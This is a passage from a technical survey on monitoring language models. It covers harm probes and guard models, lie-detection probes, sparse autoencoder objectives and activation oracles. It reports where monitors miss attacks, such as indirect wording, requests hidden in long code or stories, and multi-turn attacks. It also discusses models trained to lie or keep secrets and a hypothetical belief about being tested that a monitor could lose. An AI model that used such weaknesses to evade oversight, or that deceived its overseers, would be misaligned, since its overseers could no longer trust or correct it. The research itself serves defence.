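The probes caught refused requests about three times as often as answered ones, a difference that their AUROCs do not show. Combining monitors hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. When either of two monitors could raise the alarm and their combined false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor.

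Wording seems to be a large part of the cause. In Qwen3Guard, Karne calculated the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, then added it to the activations for other indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so bluntness alone made the guard more likely to flag a request. Karne ran this experiment on one guard model and not on the probes.

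The proposed fix is to train on several wordings of each request. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, again with the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary prompts raised false alarms.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
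| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When only the harmful training requests came in three wordings, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Including harmless requests in three wordings as well mostly corrected this. Karne also tried a more common fix for false alarms, adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Combined with the original wordings, these prompts left the guard catching only 4% of the answered requests. The added prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard had learned to discount indirect requests.

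Karne did not try training probes on more varied data. Fine-tuning changed the guard's layers, whereas a probe can only reweight what Gemma already computes, so more varied data would help a probe only if Gemma's activations distinguish indirect harmful requests from indirect harmless ones. Nobody has tested whether they do for these requests.

### Harm or the decision to refuse

The guard models had no access to Gemma's activations, yet they also did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. A gap between refused and answered requests therefore doesn't prove that a monitor is detecting the model's decision to refuse. The wording of the requests may instead have caused errors in both the monitor and the model.

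Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, devised a test to separate these explanations. They take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the AUROC with which B's monitor predicts B's. Their statistic is

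$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose the two monitors respond only to the text and agree on the score for each prompt. If that score predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it predicts B's with an AUROC of 0.3, because B answered exactly the prompts that A refused. $\Pi$ is then 0. It is positive if each monitor follows its own model's decisions.

They ran the test on 15 models, reading Latent Guard's score at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and opens the model's turn. The model generates the first word of its reply from its activations at the second position, so those activations have to reflect what it is about to do. The median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. A monitor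 therefore largely follows the model's decision when it reads the end of the template, but mostly does not when it reads the end of the request.

Mishra and colleagues measured detection on 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, most of them reworded to look like the other class. They set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

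| Detector | Training examples | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 200 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 200 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 4,000 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 4,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
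| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.81 | 40% |

The median gain was 7.4 percentage points when Mishra and colleagues compared the monitor with the same model's refusals, which is smaller than the difference between 32% and 44%. Some of that gain may come from how they counted refusals, by searching replies for a list of standard phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all of which this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The audit did not sample specifically from the prompts that the monitor flagged, so it can't show how much of the gain was real.

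Linear probes at the template token performed worse when trained on more labels. A probe trained on 100 examples per class caught 8.2 points more harmful prompts than the model refused, but one trained on 2,000 per class caught 2.5 points fewer and had a lower $\Pi$. If the activations there contained a strong harm signal separate from the refusal decision, more harm labels should have helped the probe find it. Mishra and colleagues also found that lower $\Pi$ went with smaller gains over the model's refusals across 38 detectors that differed in method, position and training data. Every detector with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 had a median gain of 4 to 10 points, and none with $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained more than 3.

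The linear probe on activations from the end of the request did about as well as a classifier on ordinary sentence embeddings, except on harmful prompts wrapped in persuasive arguments. On those, its AUROC was 0.11 higher, and it did better in all 15 models. A linear probe could therefore get some information about harm from the activations that it could not get from the embeddings. On familiar prompts, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even the word-frequency classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98.

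### Instructed lies as a substitute for deception

Researchers often train deception probes on substitute examples, which they produce by telling models to lie. They have few examples of models deceiving people unprompted, and it is hard to establish that a model knew its statement was false.

Work of this kind usually follows the design of Apollo Research's 2025 probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses that design with 306 true statements. Each statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and is cut off five words before the end both times. The probe reads only the unfinished statement. Its training data therefore contains no lies, and the loss rewards the probe for detecting any trace of the instruction that remains in the activations.

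A probe meant to detect lies can score well without detecting them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the replies made no claim that could be true or false, but they did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers. Instructed lies also differ from unprompted ones. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases when lying was merely useful and in 88% when the prompt told it to, and its unprompted lies used a narrower range of tactics. The prompts that told it to lie also included worked examples, which may explain some of that difference.

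How much this reduces detection varies greatly between studies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on instructed lies detected the resulting deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on unprompted deception. The probe trained on unprompted deception detected instructed lies with almost no loss, at an AUROC of 0.999. However, the 0.918 figure is for the best combination of token positions, and probes trained to tell invention from omission did not transfer from instructed to unprompted lies.

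Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger drop. They compared a truthful and a deceptive response to the same scenario and checked whether the probe scored the deceptive one higher. For Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it nearly always did so on instructed lies but was close to chance on unprompted ones. The unprompted sample was small, and some of its lies were half-hearted. In one, an AI system that has delivered only 60% of the food it promised to refugee shelters claims to be meeting 82% of its commitments, then admits in the next paragraph that deliveries were 40% short. The probe gave this response a lie probability of 0.16, against 0.20 for the truthful one.

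In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute fine-tuned 13 models to lie about something, such as their belief about the user's gender. One model uses feminine forms for the user when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

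| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's design still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. Fine-tuning wasn't the main problem, because the probe still performed near chance when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt instead of training. This suggests that the probe doesn't generalise to this style of lie. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably was responsible for its failure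 on the trained version. A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answers reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the way the lies were selected favoured it.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected Apollo's report that its probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses, and fixing this lowered recall on Apollo's role-play dataset to 73.2%.

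The main public test of whether lie detectors generalise is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. It includes both prompted lies and lies that models learned in training. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions classifier both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. The benchmark inspired the leaderboard for a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors, according to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*.

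Some of the low scores may reflect errors in the benchmark. In one setting, a model answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly in a neutral context, then incorrectly under pressure. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. They also question whether some of the trained models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. For instance, the benchmark's "gender secret" model assumed the user was male in only 49% of new situations where gender was relevant.

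More varied training instructions don't seem to be enough to make probes generalize. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) introduces pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's design on these pairs, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Fine-tuning the model's own layers doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this with lies the model had actually told. AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

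### Combining scores across tokens

The way a probe combines token scores can make it miss a signal that is clearly present in the activations. Suppose a probe scores each of 20 harmful tokens at 4 and each harmless token at −1, and raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. The harmful passage may be the whole input or sit in the middle of a longer document. An attention probe in this example gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one.

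| Method | Passage alone | In 1,000 tokens | In 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 4 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4 | 0.45 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest 10-token average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a long enough document the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones even if the probe gives them little attention. The maximum avoids this but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 happens to score 4, the maximum raises an alarm on about 1% of harmless 1,000-token documents and on almost every harmless document of 900,000 tokens. A 10-token average is safer, since one such token among nine ordinary ones gives −0.5. (The last token does better in practice than in this example, because attention can carry information forward to it from earlier text.)

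The best type of probe depends on the task. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention probes on deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations, and none was best on all three. In their high-stakes training examples, 53% of the tokens belonged to the chat template. These tokens were identical in both classes and diluted the average, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them.

Kramár and colleagues faced the extreme version of the problem with Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. They hid cyberattack requests among long stretches of computer code and tested probes trained on short prompts. Their preferred design combines attention with short windows:

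$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

$v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is its attention weight. The probe calculates ten such scores with different learned weights and combines them.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
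| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum instead of average | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. All the probes read the same frozen Gemini activations, so the information needed to detect those attacks was available to it. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

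### Cost and performance in production

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe had an overall error close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's at a tiny fraction of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone. Another setting of this combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the uncertainty on these comparisons is large.

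The probe was weaker against disguised attacks. It missed 42% of the prompts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden an attack inside a story, twice as many as Flash did. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. Sending uncertain cases to Flash doesn't catch attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

Lie-detection probes may work better on more capable models. In 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to monitor for prompted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe during training to decide which of a model's responses needed a more careful reviewer. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from a trained model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. In most of their models, a probe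 trained on the same kind of data as the task caught 90% of lies while flagging under 3% of truthful responses. When they trained the probe on a different collection of lies, it flagged over 30% of truthful responses from Qwen models while catching the same share of lies.

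## Changing what a sparse dictionary is trained to preserve

Leaving a concept out of an ordinary SAE's dictionary raises the loss by $p\,s^2$, where $p$ is how often the concept appears and $s$ is the length of the vector it adds to the activation. Neither depends on whether the concept matters for safety. End-to-end training replaces $s^2$ with the concept's effect on the model's predictions. Training on text from one domain raises $p$ for that domain's concepts. Supervised SAEs add a label-dependent term to the loss, and the labels can be safety labels. Most of this work measures how well the new dictionary reproduces or explains the model, and only a few experiments test a safety detector.

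### End-to-end SAEs

A feature can make up much of an activation and still have little effect on the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore train the SAE to leave the language model's predictions unchanged. They insert the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activation, and keep the language model frozen during training.

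They measure the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible next token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, and the model with the SAE gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

This is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model splits its prediction 70/30 between two words and the altered model splits it 50/50, the divergence is about 0.08. The end-to-end loss is

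$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

It has the usual sparsity penalty but no reconstruction error. The SAE could therefore produce the right predictions by a route through the later layers that the original model doesn't use. To discourage this, a second version adds the reconstruction error at every later layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}+\frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{h}_k-h_k\rVert_2^2$$

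Here the SAE is at layer $\ell$ of $L$, $h_k$ is the original residual stream at layer $k$, and $\hat{h}_k$ is the stream with the SAE in place. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
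| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed at least roughly twice as many active latents as either alternative. Giving it twice the training data or a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long because every step runs the rest of the language model.

The SAE trained on KL alone also learned quite different latents in two runs with different random seeds, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on particular latents. The version that includes later layers learned similar latents across seeds. Another drawback of the KL-only SAE is that its reconstructions at layer 6 were only about a third as long as the original activations.

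Both versions can merge distinctions that matter little for prediction. For example, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "killed by", "posted by" and "led by", whereas the version with later layers had latents that fired on the word in a broad range of contexts. The narrower latents might be useful for monitoring violence. Braun and colleagues didn't test a safety detector, so it's unclear how often this would matter.

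### A belief that changes no predictions

In Braun and colleagues' method, "end-to-end" means that the SAE is trained for next-token prediction rather than for the safety question, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Suppose a model's activations sometimes represent the belief that the current conversation is a safety test. The belief adds a vector of length 3, at right angles to everything else, and the sparsity weight $\lambda$ is 1. The developer trains the SAE on web pages, where this belief changes none of the model's predictions. The table gives the loss on each token where the belief is present, assuming a latent for it would fire at full strength.

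| Training loss | With a latent for the belief | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error plus sparsity penalty | 0 + 3 = 3 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| KL plus sparsity penalty | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

KL training removes the latent that reconstruction training keeps, so a monitor that reads the KL-trained SAE's code would miss the belief, although a probe on raw activations could find it. The belief might still change what the model does after release, for instance by making it behave well only when it thinks someone is checking.

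The KL loss includes delayed effects, because later tokens can attend to the altered activations. Dropping a belief that changes a prediction 200 tokens later increases the loss, provided the training text contains such a case. But the loss is an average, so dropping a rare concept increases it only slightly, as in reconstruction training.

Adding the later layers to the loss partly protects the belief. The residual stream carries the belief forward, so dropping it causes an error at each later layer, and a large enough $\beta$ would make the latent worth keeping. But Braun and colleagues found that an SAE of this kind at layer 10 of GPT-2 small lost most of the information along the direction in which the activations vary most. Except at the first token of a text, the reconstructed values along that direction had a correlation of only 0.26 with the original ones.

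GPT-2 hardly uses those values. When Braun and colleagues replaced them with values from other texts, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.01, the smallest change for any of the 30 leading directions. The ordinary SAE preserved the direction faithfully, but had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from it, compared with 2 in the end-to-end SAE. The direction mostly marks the first token of a text, so a safety monitor would lose little without it. A hidden belief with equally little effect on the predictions could disappear in the same way.

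The KL loss also has an advantage over reconstruction, which dropped the harm coordinate in the two-coordinate example. If harm determined whether the model refused, and the training text included harmful requests and their replies, the KL loss would penalize the SAE for dropping that coordinate. However, the SAE would only need to keep what influences the reply. In a model trained to refuse, that might be the decision to refuse, which is a poor signal for detecting harmful requests that the model answers.

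### A short fine-tune

Much of the benefit to prediction doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an ordinary SAE and switches to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

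Karvonen resets $\alpha$ for each batch so that the two terms are equally large. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the original model's prediction loss and its loss with the SAE inserted. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. The savings can be much larger because ordinary training can store activations once and reuse them. In one scenario with six SAEs at the middle layer, Karvonen calculates that end-to-end training needs up to 48 times as much compute to collect activations.

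The mixed loss also favors keeping the hidden belief, because dropping it would add 4.5 to the loss (half of the squared error), while keeping it adds a sparsity penalty of 3. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same prediction loss as the mixture but much worse reconstruction, which is a good reason to use the mixture for a monitor.

Karvonen ran the fine-tuned SAEs through *SAEBench* but did not test a safety detector. ReLU SAEs improved on single-latent probing and causal editing. Changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start did worse than ordinary ones on absorption and causal editing, although their prediction loss was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs. Karvonen suggests that their latents may be more faithful to the model's computation but harder to match to human concepts. If so, a monitor that relies on a few labelled latents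 would work less well with these SAEs.

### Gradients and later layers

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the reconstruction loss but change which latents can contribute to the reconstruction. When they disturbed GPT-2's activations, the effect on the prediction loss could differ by a factor of 1,000 depending on the direction of the disturbance, so the size of the disturbance predicted the effect poorly. The gradient of the prediction loss, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the activation moves in each direction, predicted it better.

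Their SAE therefore ranks latents by strength and estimated effect together, and keeps the top $k$. The score of latent $i$ is

$$z_i\left(1+\gamma\,\left|d_i^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\right|\right)$$

where $z_i$ is its strength before selection, $d_i$ is its direction in the dictionary and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss. They set $\gamma$ to 100,000. A latent for the hidden belief, with a strength of 3 and no effect on the loss, would score 3. A latent with a strength of 0.5 and a gradient term of 0.001 would score 50.5. The belief would probably lose its place, though the loss still counts the resulting error.

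With the same number of active latents, these SAEs did slightly less damage to GPT-2's predictions than TopK SAEs did. At 32 active latents, 34% of the dictionary was unused, compared with 43% for TopK. Steering with their latents raised the probability of the associated words, on average, more than five times as much as steering with TopK latents did. These results from Olmo and colleagues cover prediction and steering, not detection. A monitor that applied the same selection rule to users' requests would need a backward pass through the later layers for each request, which would remove much of the speed advantage of reading activations.

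In the latest work along these lines, *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) study how features develop across a model's layers by treating the layers as steps in time. They prove that, under a condition their measurements support, the directions with the most variance cannot all be the ones that carry information across layers. They propose penalizing a dictionary when its features, after another layer of computation, no longer fit within it. At the same sparsity, this penalty reduced the difference between results from two halves of the data by 41%.

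More consistent results are not necessarily more useful. The directions their theory identifies were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting how deletions would affect GPT-2's performance on a grammar task, which is some reason for caution about using these directions in a monitor.

### Training on text from one domain

Choosing different training text changes $p$ without changing the loss function. In the earlier example, omitting the nerve-agent concept added only 0.0001 to the loss because the concept appeared on one token in a million. In chemistry texts where it appeared on one token in 1,000, omitting it would add 0.1, more than the 0.04 for the formatting concept, so the nerve-agent concept would be the better use of a spare latent.

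O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while many of the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison responded to common words such as "often" or "a". The medical SAEs also left less error that a linear map could predict from the activation, which suggests they missed fewer of the features a linear probe could use.

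Nearly all the training examples were multiple-choice exam questions in a uniform format, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format rather than medicine. O'Neill and colleagues did not test a detector, and they call for experiments on practical uses.

A developer may not have millions of tokens about a rare danger. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024) start with a small set of examples, search a large general corpus for similar text and fine-tune an existing SAE on what they find. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens into 13.9 million. The resulting SAE represented far more of the rare physics words than one fine-tuned on the general corpus, and they report similar results for toxic text. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on similar documents but worsened them on physics text in another format.

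The best simple search method compared text embeddings, so it could again use topic as a proxy for harm. Given requests for malware, it might mostly find ordinary articles about computer security. Training on those articles could still help an SAE represent security concepts in more detail, but it would not specifically train the SAE to separate attack from defence.

Muhamed and colleagues also try a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

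$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$, and a larger $t$ puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, but with $t=10$ this formula gives 4.54, so improving the one bad example lowers the result most. According to Muhamed and colleagues, the method represents rare concepts better but gives less precise control over individual ones. It cannot distinguish a rare danger from rare nonsense, since the SAE may reconstruct both badly.

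Their main practical test used a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. Removing gender-related latents with the specialised SAE gave 12.5% better accuracy on the worst-affected group than removing them with a general SAE. They suggest detecting deception as a future use.

The direct evidence on safety detectors comes from Bricken and colleagues, who added biology text to the training data, and DeepMind, which fine-tuned on chat data. These changes mostly improved detection. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found refusal latents in SAEs trained on chat data but not in those trained on general text.

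### Adding labels to the loss

Training a sparse dictionary with labels doesn't necessarily teach it to preserve what a safety monitor needs. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE together with a small classifier that reads some of its latents. The classifier is trained to reproduce the language model's own predictions, including the wrong ones. If the language model mistook a threat for a joke, the loss would reward latents that support the same mistake. This suits the paper's aim of explaining how a model classifies text, but a monitor meant to catch the model's errors would need true labels.

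Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, use external labels. They reserve one latent for a concept such as toxicity and train the SAE on

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}-\left[y\log\sigma(h_0)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(h_0))\right]$$

where $h_0$ is the reserved latent's value before selection, $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and $y$ is the label. Each token receives the label of its whole prompt. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the reserved latent rose steadily with the toxicity of the text, including in ToxicChat, which the training data did not contain. It also separated safe from unsafe prompts when they trained it on safety labels. Decision trees needed up to 98% fewer branching points to reach an F1 score of 0.9 than they did with an ordinary SAE's latents.

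The ToxicChat result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the toxicity scores for both collections came from the same automated grader, Perspective API. The latent may have partly learned patterns specific to that tool's scoring.

A later version, Guided SAE, handles several concepts at once. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared Guided SAE's best single latent for each concept with an ordinary SAE's.

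| Concept | Accuracy, ordinary SAE | Accuracy, Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Private information (average of 24 types) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

On average, an ordinary SAE needed 41 latents to match one guided latent, so the information was often present but spread across many latents. Toxicity improved least, perhaps because it combines several concepts, such as hate speech and profanity.

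These comparisons don't show that a guided latent detects a concept better than a probe on raw activations, and SCAR's design gives a reason to doubt that it would. Its reserved latent, $h_0$, is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus an offset, and the label term is the loss of an ordinary linear probe. The latent is therefore a linear probe on raw activations whose weights also have to help with reconstruction. Having a labelled latent in the dictionary is convenient for inspection and steering, but a separate probe should detect the concept about as well.

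*AlignSAE* (2025) describes a similar design with one reserved latent for each kind of relation between facts, alongside at least 10,000 free latents. It trains the reserved latents to identify the relation in a question given to GPT-2, which is not a safety task. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a bottleneck inside the language model with one bit that represents whether a prompt is safe. A second stage of training makes the model's replies depend on that bit, so the bit controls the model as well as monitoring it.

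Guided SAEs need labels before training, which removes one of the main reasons to use an SAE. Giving the labels more weight also made reconstruction slightly worse. Fine-tuning an existing SAE with the labels, rather than training with them from the start, raised the accuracy of the latents for private information from 0.64 to 0.76 but quadrupled the reconstruction error. Härle and colleagues note that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical. For a danger that nobody has labelled, such as the hidden belief about being tested, the dictionary still depends on the reconstruction term.

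## Training language models to read activations

A sparse dictionary can reveal a hidden belief only if some of its latents represent that belief. A language model trained to read activations could describe the belief in words, even if nobody had labelled it in advance. Researchers have trained such models with three kinds of loss, none of which is defined in terms of harm or deception.

| Reader | Input | What the loss rewards |
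|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoders and activation oracles | Activations and a question | Giving the answer in the training data |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | A short list of active concepts | Predicting the text that comes next |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | One activation | Writing a description from which another model can rebuild the activation |

### Answering questions about activations

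Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in front of a conversation and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a copy of the target model, called the decoder, to give those answers when it received the target model's activations. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QA}}=-\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},\,q,\,h)$$

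where $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is token $t$ of the answer and $h$ stands for the activations. Some examples include activations from the conversation but not from the instruction, so the decoder has to work out the instruction from the traces it left.

Earlier methods inserted activations into a model that had not been trained to read them. Barez and colleagues say that fine-tuning fixes one problem with this approach, which is that the decoder receives a kind of input it has never had before. They list generalisation as an open difficulty.

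*Activation Oracles* extends the recipe to about a million examples by adding classification and text prediction. Roughly 600,000 of the examples ask the oracle for up to 20 nearby tokens. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token per activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

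$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$, so activations from different layers arrive on the same scale. The oracle therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length.

The researchers tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. One group of Gemma models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On Llama models that followed hidden encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, never on those from a model with a secret. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, they did worse than a method that uses no activations and instead has the model finish a user's message that begins with words like "The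 secret is".

Training the oracle to predict nearby text helped, even though these tests are more like question answering. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared two training sets of 400,000 examples. One contained only questions and classification tasks, while the other was 60% text prediction. The oracle trained on the second set did better on most tests. This suggests that a training objective less similar to the final question can teach an oracle more if it exposes the oracle to more varied activations.

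### Text inversion

Training on text prediction makes oracles good at recovering the words near an activation, so an oracle may answer a question by reconstructing the text and reasoning about it. Researchers call this text inversion. A monitor that works this way adds little, because a language model could read the text directly and more accurately.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, tested an activation oracle with pairs of mathematics problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They took phrases such as "That means we only need to" that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions, so the words were the same but the model's state presumably differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

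The oracle was also tested on detecting sycophancy in cases where a hint about the user's preference had reversed the model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe. The test was small, and the probe was scored on its own training data, so the true gap may be smaller. In another test, a language model judged about half of the oracle's answers vague or generic.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen models were hiding information about topics that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, and fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship.

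Other results do require some reading of activations. Jakkli and colleagues shifted a model's activations towards a pirate persona, so slightly that a language model detected nothing odd in the text, but the oracle detected the shift. *Activation Oracles* fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with it. This accuracy is low, but the answers could not have come from the prompt.

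### Better questions for oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) traces some of these problems to LatentQA's questions. The activations often don't contain the answer in an easily readable form. The loss still requires an answer, so the oracle learns to guess instead of saying that it doesn't know.

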